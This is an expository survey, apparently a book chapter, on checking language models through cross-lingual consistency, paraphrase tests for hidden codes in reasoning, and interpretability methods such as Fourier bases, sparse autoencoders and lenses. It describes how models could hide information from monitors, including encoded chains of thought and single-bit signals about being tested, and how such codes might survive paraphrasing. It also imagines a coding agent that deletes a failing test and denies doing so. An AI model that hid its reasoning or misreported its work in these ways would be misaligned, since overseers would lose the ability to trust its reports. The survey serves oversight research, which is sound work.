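Swiss referenda are unusually useful for comparing a model's answers across languages, because official texts explain every national referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models of early 2026 the official summaries of 48 referenda and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the German summaries, so the comparison covers the other eight models. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referenda, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6, 58% for Llama 4 Maverick and 50% for Mistral Large. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is unreliable because the model refused 42% of the questions in that language.

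These percentages need the same correction for chance that Goel and colleagues apply to agreement between models. Grok 4.20 was consistent on 83% of the referenda and DeepSeek V3.2 on 81%. Grok voted yes on only 6% to 17% of proposals, depending on the language. A model that votes no that often would give the same answer in all four languages about 61% of the time even if its votes in each language were unrelated. For DeepSeek, which voted yes a little over half the time, the figure is about 14%, so its consistency is more impressive than Grok's.

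A referendum has no "true" vote, so an inconsistency between languages shows that the language of the question influenced the vote, but doesn't prove a factual error. High consistency is also hard to interpret, because a model that remembered the actual results would vote the same way in every language, and GPT-5.4's votes matched those results 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in this match rate for referenda held after a model's release, but there were few of these to test.

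He also varied how much of the official text the models saw, from the summary alone to the full text with arguments for and against. Their votes were the same on 81% to 96% of the referenda. P doesn't strictly hold here, because a new argument is a legitimate reason to change one's vote.

Factual questions avoid some of these complications, but the answers still vary. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same trivia questions to 30 models in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled each answer repeatedly from four openly available models, to avoid mistaking random variation in a single answer for a difference between languages. The distributions of answers still differed between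 languages.

Sometimes the right answer depends on the language. Someone who asks in Japanese which painkiller to buy probably needs one sold in Japan. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that researchers often treat any difference between languages as a model error. Some medical datasets, for example, use Spanish physicians' answers as the correct ones in every language, although nobody consulted physicians in other countries. If the language of a question carries information about the person asking, a faithful translation is a different question, so a different answer doesn't violate the rule that equivalent questions should get the same answer.

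### When a model reads one language less well

A model may answer differently in two languages because it understands one of them less well, even when the translation is perfect and there is a single right answer. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) studied the size of this effect by giving five models from 2026 the same 150 articles in 18 languages. The articles came from the publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, which people translate into many languages that other test sets lack. The questions and answers stayed in English, so only the language of the article changed.

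The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with a reference answer. On the more demanding questions, the average score was 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 lower across 16 other languages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084). That is about 17% lower, which doesn't mean that the models got 17% more questions wrong. All five models scored lower in the other languages, by amounts ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest score in English. When the researchers repeated the test three times on 40 of the articles, the gap stayed between 0.070 and 0.079, so random variation can't explain it.

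Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a model that reads the English article can reuse its exact words, and many of the reference answers came from the same English text. The 0.061 gap for Portuguese, a language with plenty of training data, fits this explanation. On average, the other languages lost only 0.016 more than Portuguese, though Ayacucho Quechua lost 0.059 more and Swahili slightly less. Human judges provided some independent evidence of a gap, preferring the answer from the language with more digital resources in 61.6% of the 138 comparisons where they had a preference. However, they agreed poorly when they rated answers one at a time.

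A smaller experiment with 36 questions and four of the models compared scores with and without the article. Having the article raised the score by 0.147 in English but by only 0.006 in Fon, a West African language. If the sample is representative, a model answering questions about a text in Fon is mostly guessing from what it already knows. Comparing its answers in the two languages would then reveal little about whether it treats the content differently in each.

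Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Fon. Its safety training may not carry over to Fon, or it may not have understood what the user wanted. An overseer can test the second explanation by asking harmless questions about the same text in both languages. If the model answers them equally well in both, poor comprehension is unlikely to have caused the difference. The average gap of 0.078 can't replace this test, because the gap varies with the language, the model and the type of question.

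In a sample chosen to include many cases of possible loss, an automatic judge classed 22.9% of the answers from the other languages as incomplete and 1.5% as contradicting the reference. A consistency check based only on contradictions would therefore miss most of these losses. Counting every difference as an inconsistency would flag many answers that are merely less complete.

### Models that are consistently wrong

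The main objection to all these checks is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. This is a serious problem because the answers all come from one model, so whatever misled it once is likely to mislead it again. Some bad strategies guarantee consistency. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and a model that votes no on everything is consistent across languages.

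A hypothetical model answers 100 questions in two languages. Both answers are right on 60 questions, only the English answer is right on 20, only the other answer is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. The English answers are therefore right 80% of the time. If the two wrong answers match on 5 of the last 15 questions, the model gives the same answer in both languages on 65 questions and is right on 60 of those, or 92%. If they match on all 15, it gives the same answer on 75 questions and is right on 80% of them, so agreement gives no extra reason to trust the English answer. The model also looks more consistent (75% instead of 65%) although it is no more accurate. True-or-false questions always produce this worse case, because two wrong answers to the same question must match.

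*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses a one-directional score, the percentage of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. In the example, this is 60 out of 80, or 75%, regardless of how often the wrong answers match. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers into both right, one right and both wrong before comparing methods, because a more accurate model automatically becomes more consistent. Both solutions require an answer key, which the original scheme was meant to avoid.

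Training can also affect accuracy and consistency differently. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that produced the highest accuracy on questions like those in training did not produce the highest consistency, and the largest gains in consistency did not carry over to freely written answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better.

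Despite the objection, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong. If a model contradicts itself on 20 of 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy can't be higher than 90%. Passing every check doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a model could answer all 200 questions wrongly without contradicting itself.

Using more kinds of checks makes them harder to pass by a trick. The forecaster that always answers 50% fails the conditional check, because it gives 0.5 for both events happening together when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a forecaster that coherently overrates one political party in every forecast could pass all ten checks, and only election results or other outside evidence would expose it.

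Deliberate lies raise the same difficulty. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. That assumption seems plausible for a long, detailed story, but not for a short denial. A coding agent that deleted a failing test could answer "no" whenever anyone asks whether it did so, in any language, and pass every check of this kind.

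## Rewriting a model's text to see whether its plain meaning carries the information

An overseer can reword a model's text and check whether it still helps the model as much. Suppose a model writes notes on a problem and then uses them to find the answer. If the notes help only because of their plain meaning, a paraphrase should help about as much. If the paraphrase doesn't help, the notes may have helped for some other reason, which a person reading them would have missed.

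### Measuring what a rewriting destroys

The test needs a text m, a task for which the text is useful, and a measure V of its usefulness, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly with the text in front of it. The overseer measures V(m), applies a rewriting T that should keep the meaning the same, measures V again and subtracts:

loss = V(m) − V(T(m))

A large loss suggests that the text carried information its human readers did not see. The test's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't have to guess what a hidden code might look like. But V must measure how useful the text is to the model that relies on it, because removing a hidden code makes no difference to a person who can't read it.

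In an invented example, two models each answer 1,000 mathematics problems without notes, with their own notes, and with another model's paraphrase of those notes.

| Correct answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 20% | 20% |
| With its own notes, V(m) | 80% | 80% |
| With paraphrased notes, V(T(m)) | 77% | 35% |
| Loss | 3 points | 45 points |

The notes raise each model's score by 60 points. Model A loses 5% of that benefit when its notes are paraphrased, which could easily be due to chance. Model B loses 75%, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that its notes contain a code. The paraphrase may have left out a step of the solution, or its style may have confused the model. The overseer can check for missing steps by asking people to solve the problems from each version of the notes. If they also do much worse with the paraphrase, it removed real content. The overseer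 can check for confusion by changing only the layout of the notes and seeing whether the score drops.

The first row of the table, which shows Model A's score without notes, is needed to interpret the effect of paraphrasing. If Model A had solved 79% of the problems without notes, paraphrasing the notes could hardly have lowered its score, whatever they contained.

### Explanations that one model writes for another

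In a natural language autoencoder, the model that writes the explanation and the model that reads it could easily develop a private code. Training rewards them mainly for accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In some of Anthropic's early runs, the explanations became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up. The researchers then began training the models on ordinary summaries before rewarding them for reconstruction, and the explanations stayed readable.

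Readable text can still contain a code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the rewriting test to explanations of activations from Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Here m is the explanation, and V is the fraction of variance explained (FVE) when the activations are rebuilt from it.

| Rewriting | What it changes | Effect on FVE |
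|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bullet points | Order | Small drop |
| Paraphrasing | Wording | Small drop |
| Translating into French | Language | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | Removes contradictory claims | Large drop |
| Summarizing | Shortens the text to two or three sentences | Large drop |

The paper plots these drops but doesn't give numbers for them in the text. For scale, the autoencoders typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. If a private code tied to English wording had produced much of this gain, translation into French should have undone it, and the loss from translation should have grown during training. Neither happened. The losses from shuffling, paraphrasing and translation stayed small even as the writing in the explanations got steadily worse, so the decline in style doesn't seem to have been a sign of a developing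 code.

The large drops are harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute them to removed content, which is surely part of the explanation, since condensing several paragraphs into two or three sentences leaves things out. Another of their experiments supports this. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, as one would expect if the second model relies on the claims' meaning.

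However, deleting a false claim related to the original text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. For example, an explanation might name a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions, and the name would still help the second model by indicating that the text is about Korean history. A person who took the claim literally would be misled. Rewriting for coherence probably removes some such claims, so part of the large drop may come from losing information that the explanation conveyed through false claims. This is a gap between the explanation's literal meaning and what the second model infers from it, though it isn't a secret code. One could investigate it by deleting the same amount of text at random and checking whether the coherence rewrite causes a larger drop.

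The loss from the coherence rewrites and summaries may also have grown late in training, though the researchers are not sure. They expect that pushing training hard enough would eventually produce a hidden code, but they have not seen one in their runs. The favourable result therefore may not hold for an autoencoder trained for longer or with different rewards.

### Paraphrasing a chain of thought

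Three years earlier, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had used the same test on written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether a model's phrasing, rather than the content of its reasoning, helped it reach the right answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had another model paraphrase the beginning of each chain of thought. The original model then continued the reasoning and answered.

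Two details of the design kept the test from being too easy to pass. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, so it was unlikely to solve the problem and improve the reasoning. The researchers also paraphrased only part of each chain, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the model being tested could have copied it from the paraphrase.

The model was about as accurate with paraphrased reasoning as with the original on almost all the tasks. Writing out its reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems, but changed it by less than 5 points on each of the other seven tasks and lowered it on one of them. Losing information from the reasoning would therefore have made little difference to accuracy on those seven tasks, so the algebra problems provide most of the evidence that the wording carried no hidden information.

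Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied rewriting as a safeguard against hidden codes. They first showed that such a code can improve a model's performance. Without written reasoning, a version of GPT-3.5 matched its answers to a user's political views 54% of the time. After they trained it to use a simple code, it did so 80% of the time, though the plain meaning of its text revealed nothing about the user. They then asked whether paraphrasing could destroy such codes without spoiling the text.

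A good paraphrasing safeguard should greatly reduce how much hidden information someone who knows the code can recover, while only slightly reducing the quality of the answer, so both must be measured. To avoid underestimating the danger, Roger and Greenblatt hid random messages with the strongest methods they could devise, including some that models of the time probably could not have managed unaided. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased them, on the theory that a weaker model is less likely to interpret a code and preserve it.

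Under the best conditions, at most about 3 bits of hidden information survived per kilobyte of text, enough to pick one of eight messages in roughly 170 words. The quality of solutions to maths problems barely fell, while performance on open-ended requests fell by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this low rate would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for long calculations, which need many intermediate results. The low rate is less reassuring for short signals, since a model could use a single bit to tell a later copy of itself whether it is being tested.

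### Tests on newer models

Today's reasoning models, unlike the models of 2023, go through long reinforcement learning, which might accidentally reward them for using a hidden code. Researchers looked for such a code in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). They collected 10,000 of its chains of thought that had led to correct answers in mathematics and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of the underlying base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the original chains and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried essential information, the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse.

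The two copies were about equally accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems. The text helped much more on these problems than on most of the tasks in the 2023 study. Models did poorly when the researchers trained them to answer after an empty chain of thought or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Paraphrasing each chain in pieces, which was less consistent, gave somewhat worse results, especially for smaller base models. This could be because it destroyed more of a hidden code, or because smaller models find inconsistent text harder to learn from.

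The paraphrases did not always preserve the meaning of the originals. In one published example, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then starts to double-check. At that point, the paraphrase reads "This is wrong." Mistakes like this should lower the second copy's accuracy, so the small loss is stronger evidence against a code.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* suggested a stronger test: paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still writing it. The model would have to continue from the paraphrase without being retrained. Anthropic had briefly tried this and found that it distracted the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7%. Any loss from paraphrasing the blocks would have included this effect, so it could not have shown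 that the reasoning contained a code.

Both of these experiments looked for a code that might not exist. To find out whether the test would catch one, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to write their reasoning in code. They measured usefulness by the probability p that the model gives to its original answer, and scaled the result to lie between −1 and 1:

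score = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

p_orig is the probability with the original reasoning, and p_para is the probability with the paraphrase. The numerator is the loss with its sign reversed, so a score near 0 means paraphrasing did no harm, and a strongly negative score is a warning. The scaling makes the score very sensitive when the model is almost certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 gives −0.67, nearly as bad as the −0.74 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A single score is hard to interpret, so Liu and colleagues compare each model with the same model before the special training.

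On all three kinds of puzzle tested, the score distinguished the models that wrote in code from a healthy version. Two different paraphrasing models gave similar results. But the signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on one kind of puzzle. A developer who tested only the finished model might miss a code that would have been obvious a few thousand examples earlier.

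Liu and colleagues also trained models to fill their chains of thought with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle and work out the answer internally. Such a model should pass the paraphrase test, because it doesn't use the content of the text. They therefore added two checks, one that removes the chain of thought and one that replaces it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. If the model still reaches its answer with irrelevant reasoning, it didn't need the written content, and a good paraphrase score doesn't show where it worked out the answer.

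Evidence on the leading models of 2026 is limited. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes that a model should reason just as well when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning after every step or every few steps. This is a demanding standard, and it isn't clear how far current models meet it. The paper cites the system card for Anthropic's Mythos as a sign that current models can handle some kinds of paraphrasing, at least with additional training.

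### What can survive a rewriting

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its content. A model illustrating an idea can pick one of many examples, and its choice could carry information. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a weaker model may be unable to replace the example with an equally good one, so it will reword the sentence and keep the example. Similarly, it may not know which lines of code it can safely reorder. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that information carried by the content of the reasoning, rather than its wording, survived a standard paraphrase in four open-weight models.

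A more aggressive rewriting could replace the examples and drop optional details, which would leave fewer places for a code. But it would also remove more of the real content, making any loss harder to attribute to a code. The coherence rewrites and summaries of the autoencoders' explanations had this problem. Using several rewritings helps because each tests for different codes. Translation disrupts codes that depend on particular English words, and shuffling disrupts codes that depend on order. Small losses on both are evidence only against the kinds of code that those rewritings would disrupt.

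Even the right kind of paraphrase may disrupt a hidden code only partly. If a paraphrase destroys a quarter of the hidden information and accuracy falls by 1 point, the whole code could be contributing about 4 points, assuming its contribution is proportional to how much of it survives. An overseer can estimate the fraction destroyed by planting a known message in some texts and measuring how much of it the paraphrase removes, although a model's own code might be harder to remove than the planted one.

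Developers can also weaken the test by training against it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained with a paraphraser might learn a code that survives paraphrasing. The paper suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If performance stays the same, the model probably doesn't depend on a code that this paraphraser can destroy. If training without a paraphraser does lead to a code, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one. Either way, they should keep the original text, because the model may have mentioned something revealing that it didn't need for its answer, and the paraphrase might leave it out.

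Rewriting a model's text can't reveal what the text leaves out. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint without mentioning it, paraphrasing its chain of thought would probably have changed very little, because the model could still read the hint in the prompt. The test also doesn't decode what it detects. If Model B in the invented example were using a code, the 45-point loss wouldn't show what its notes meant, and the overseer would need another view, such as the model's activations, to find out.

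## Reading the same activation in different bases

A person who looks at an activation as a list of several thousand numbers won't see much in it. Changing the basis can make the information in it visible without affecting what the model does. Suppose the next step of the model multiplies an activation h by a matrix W. Let R be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Then

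Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh)

because R⁻¹ and R cancel. The researcher reads Rh, which is the activation in new coordinates, and WR⁻¹ is the model's next step rewritten to accept those coordinates. The result is the same.

Take the toy activation (3, 1), and suppose W maps it to scores for two tokens. The score for "Paris" is the first coordinate minus the second, which is 2, and the score for "Rome" is the second coordinate, which is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activation's coordinates to about (2.83, −1.41). The score for "Paris" is now −1.41 times the second coordinate, and the score for "Rome" is 0.71 times the sum of both. The scores are still 2 and 1, but someone who inspects one coordinate at a time can now read only the score for "Paris", where before they could read only the score for "Rome".

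Most networks also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications. A common one, called ReLU, sets every negative neuron value to zero. Setting the negative coordinates of Rh to zero would give a different result, so one has to convert back to neurons before applying ReLU. Neurons therefore have a special role in the computation, even when they are a poor basis for a human reader.

### Twelve numbers on a circle

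Suppose a model stores a number n from 0 to 11 as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each step is 30 degrees, so the point has the coordinates cos(30°n) and sin(30°n). The neurons needn't line up with these coordinates. For example, each neuron could have the value cos(30°(n − s)), where the shift s differs from neuron to neuron.

| Number n | Neuron A (s = 0) | Neuron B (s = 2) | Neuron C (s = 5) | Angle on the circle |
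|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0° |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 90° |
| 6 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 180° |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 270° |

Over all twelve inputs, every neuron's activation follows the same wave from a different starting point. Someone who studied only neuron A might label it "numbers near 0". That label would be accurate, but they would miss the circle, and they couldn't tell 3 from 9 because neuron A has the same activation for both.

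A standard identity shows what the neurons have in common:

cos(30°(n − s)) = cos(30°s) cos(30°n) + sin(30°s) sin(30°n)

Every neuron is a mixture of the same two waves, cos(30°n) and sin(30°n), in proportions that depend on its shift. For neuron B the proportions are 0.50 and 0.87.

A *Fourier transform* finds such waves by rewriting a list of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each neuron's twelve values become twelve new coordinates, and only the two for one wave per turn of the circle are nonzero. The many shifted waves therefore all appear at a single frequency.

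The Fourier transform runs over the inputs, so it differs slightly from a change of basis for one activation. In a table with a row for each number and a column for each neuron, changing the basis of the activations recombines the columns, whereas the Fourier transform recombines the rows. But the two rows that remain are patterns across the neurons, and therefore directions in activation space. Using them as a basis gives the position on the circle for any single activation.

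The circle is also convenient for arithmetic. To add 7 and 8 on a clock, the model can turn by 210 degrees and then by 240 degrees. That makes 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

### Networks that add and multiply

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this arrangement in a real network. They trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the possible pairs to add numbers modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. At first the network only memorized those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to solve nearly all the others. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

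A Fourier transform over the inputs revealed how it did so. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the network's input layer used only six to any significant extent, and the later parts used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. The network was representing each number as a point on several circles at once, one for each frequency, and adding the angles. It then scored every candidate answer c by a weighted sum of the terms

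cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five frequencies k. Each cosine is largest when c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough, because an answer that is off by 8 gets 99.8% of the maximum at frequency 14 (14 × 8 = 112, just one short of a full turn). At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −99%, so the sum rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues then checked that the network depended on these frequencies. Deleting any of the five from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while deleting all the other frequencies reduced the network's error by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the neuron activations, two for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

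A researcher can easily miss such a structure by choosing the wrong basis. Earlier work found that networks that multiply modulo 113 used every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the analysis after reordering the numbers.

The trick is easier to see modulo 13, because the twelve nonzero remainders fit on a clock face. The powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10 and 7 before they repeat, so each number from 1 to 12 has its own exponent from 0 to 11. To multiply 4 by 8, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number with exponent 5 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 8 = 32 is divided by 13. Multiplication therefore becomes addition around a circle when the numbers are arranged in order of their exponents.

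None of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency when the input numbers were in their usual order, but 496 of the same neurons did when the same inputs were put in exponent order.

Nguyen found this pattern in about 80% of the networks trained from different random starting points. The paper doesn't report deletion experiments like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the evidence that the network relies on the pattern is weaker. Nguyen also knew from the mathematics of multiplication which order to try. Nobody has a comparable theory for concepts such as deception, which is the more serious limit for anyone hoping to do the same with a language model.

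### Five views of a language model's activations

Without such a theory, researchers use a language model's existing coordinates, learn new directions from data, or take directions from the model's output layer. They commonly use five views.

| View | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One activation | A value for each neuron | A concept spread over many neurons, unless the reader already knows the pattern |
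| Principal components | Many activations, to find the directions | Coordinates along directions at right angles, ordered by how much the activations vary along them | Separate directions for more concepts than the activation has dimensions |
| SAE features | One activation | A short list of active features with their strengths | Anything the features fail to rebuild |
| Logit lens | One activation | A ranking of output tokens | A concept that no single token names, or one that the layer represents differently from the output layer |
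| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranking of output tokens | A concept that no single token names, or an effect specific to one context |

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. This is why interpreting each neuron as one concept, as researchers once hoped to do, often fails.

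The first principal component of a large set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In Nguyen's network, the components looked like noise with the numbers in their usual order, but several became smooth waves with the numbers in exponent order. If the activations lie on a perfect circle, they may vary equally in two directions, and the method then has no basis for choosing cos and sin over any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane.

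SAE features don't have to be at right angles to each other, but they rebuild an activation only approximately. A concept in the part that the SAE fails to rebuild won't appear in the feature list, and nothing in the list shows that it is missing.

The logit lens applies the output matrix W to an intermediate activation. This works when the layer already uses the same coordinates as the output, which late layers do more often than early ones. For example, a toy model might represent "Paris" by the direction (0, 1) at layer 10, and later layers might turn this into (1, 0), the direction that W maps to "Paris". Applying W directly at layer 10 would then give "Paris" a low score and perhaps give an unrelated token a high one.

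Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They measure how a tiny change in the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final activation at the same position and at every later position t′. They then average over all these positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

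This gives one matrix for each layer. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by J_ℓ, normalizes the result and applies W to rank the tokens that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. In the toy example, J_ℓ would be the rotation that takes (0, 1) to (1, 0). The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, and the Jacobian lens remains readable in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens useful too, though somewhat less reliable.

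In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" as the top token across a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. The output contained only the sentence about the painting.

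The lens's readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Because J_ℓ is an average, it leaves out anything an activation does only in unusual contexts. The lens also captures only a small part of each activation. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by combining up to about 25 of the lens's token directions, the result accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

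SAE features and both lenses use more directions than the activation has dimensions. The algebra of R and R⁻¹ then no longer applies exactly, because many combinations of directions can produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues note this ambiguity for their token directions and choose one combination by requiring it to use only a few.

### Translating reasoning that a model wrote in a cipher

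When a paraphrase test suggests that a model's notes contain a code, reading the activations in a different basis can sometimes show what the notes mean. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its reasoning in ROT-13. This cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Each of their 50 questions described a famous person, such as the first American woman in space, and asked for the capital of the state where that person was born or died.

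In the middle and later layers, the logit lens's top token was often the English version of the word that the model was about to write in cipher. The method worked best around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks used it to translate whole chains of thought without the key. They took the top token at each position, dropped repeats and low-scoring tokens, and had a small language model turn the rest into readable English. Before this last step, one transcript contained the clumsy but understandable words "capital York Albany correct? because Albany remember ve heard Albany capital".

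A larger language model then rated each translation's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. The paper describes the accuracy as substantial, but it plots the ratings without giving the numbers. Translations from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Dropping the low-scoring tokens improved the translations significantly, while averaging over neighbouring layers made little difference.

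Some of this success may be due to the small language model that tidied up the transcripts. Given "Roosevelt", "born" and "Albany", it could guess most of the argument from general knowledge, making the translation look better than the lens reading behind it. One way to check is to look at the 28% of questions that the model being studied got wrong. If the translation keeps that model's mistakes, it probably reflects the model's reasoning, but if it corrects them, the tidying model is filling in the gaps.

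ROT-13 is also about as simple as a cipher can be, since every encoded word corresponds to one English word. Fang and Marks warn that a code that developed during reinforcement learning might not map so easily onto English, and that the way they prepared their model may have left its intermediate layers closer to English than those of a model that developed its own code. The experiment shows that activations can be readable even when the text isn't, but not how often a lens would work on a code that emerged in training.

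### Retraining finds different features

A clear reading in one basis can suggest that the model itself uses that basis. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can test this directly. Their training starts from random numbers determined by a value called the *seed*. If the features belonged to the model, SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one-to-one between two SAEs so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least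 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so they are very unlikely to be this similar by chance.

Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The proportion of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35% of the features in any one SAE were missing from all the others.

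Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had clear labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. An overseer who finds no feature about concealing information in one SAE has therefore learned little, because an SAE trained with another seed might have one.

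Even features that recur might not be basic units. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, it is complete, and its features can't be divided further. They tested the last two properties on SAEs of different sizes.

To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a feature improved the rebuilt activations, it supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made them worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the rebuilt activations now included it twice. Both cases were common. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features on GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 features had nothing similar. In all, 657 features of the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one.

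A drawback of larger SAEs is that they tend to merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. Or it could learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. SAE training rewards using few features at a time, so an SAE with enough features will tend to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

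Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the labels of the parts, it picked the right original feature out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the split was far from exact. The paper covers two fairly small models and doesn't identify a correct size for an SAE. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

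### Whether recurrence can pick out the right features

An overseer doesn't have to trust every decomposition equally. Features that recur across decompositions are more credible than those that appear in only one, and interventions can show which features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested the first half of this reply with 96 SAEs trained from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features were *stable*, with a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5%. These figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the models, SAE sizes and counting methods differ.

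Stable features also tended to be more important. Removing them damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial details such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

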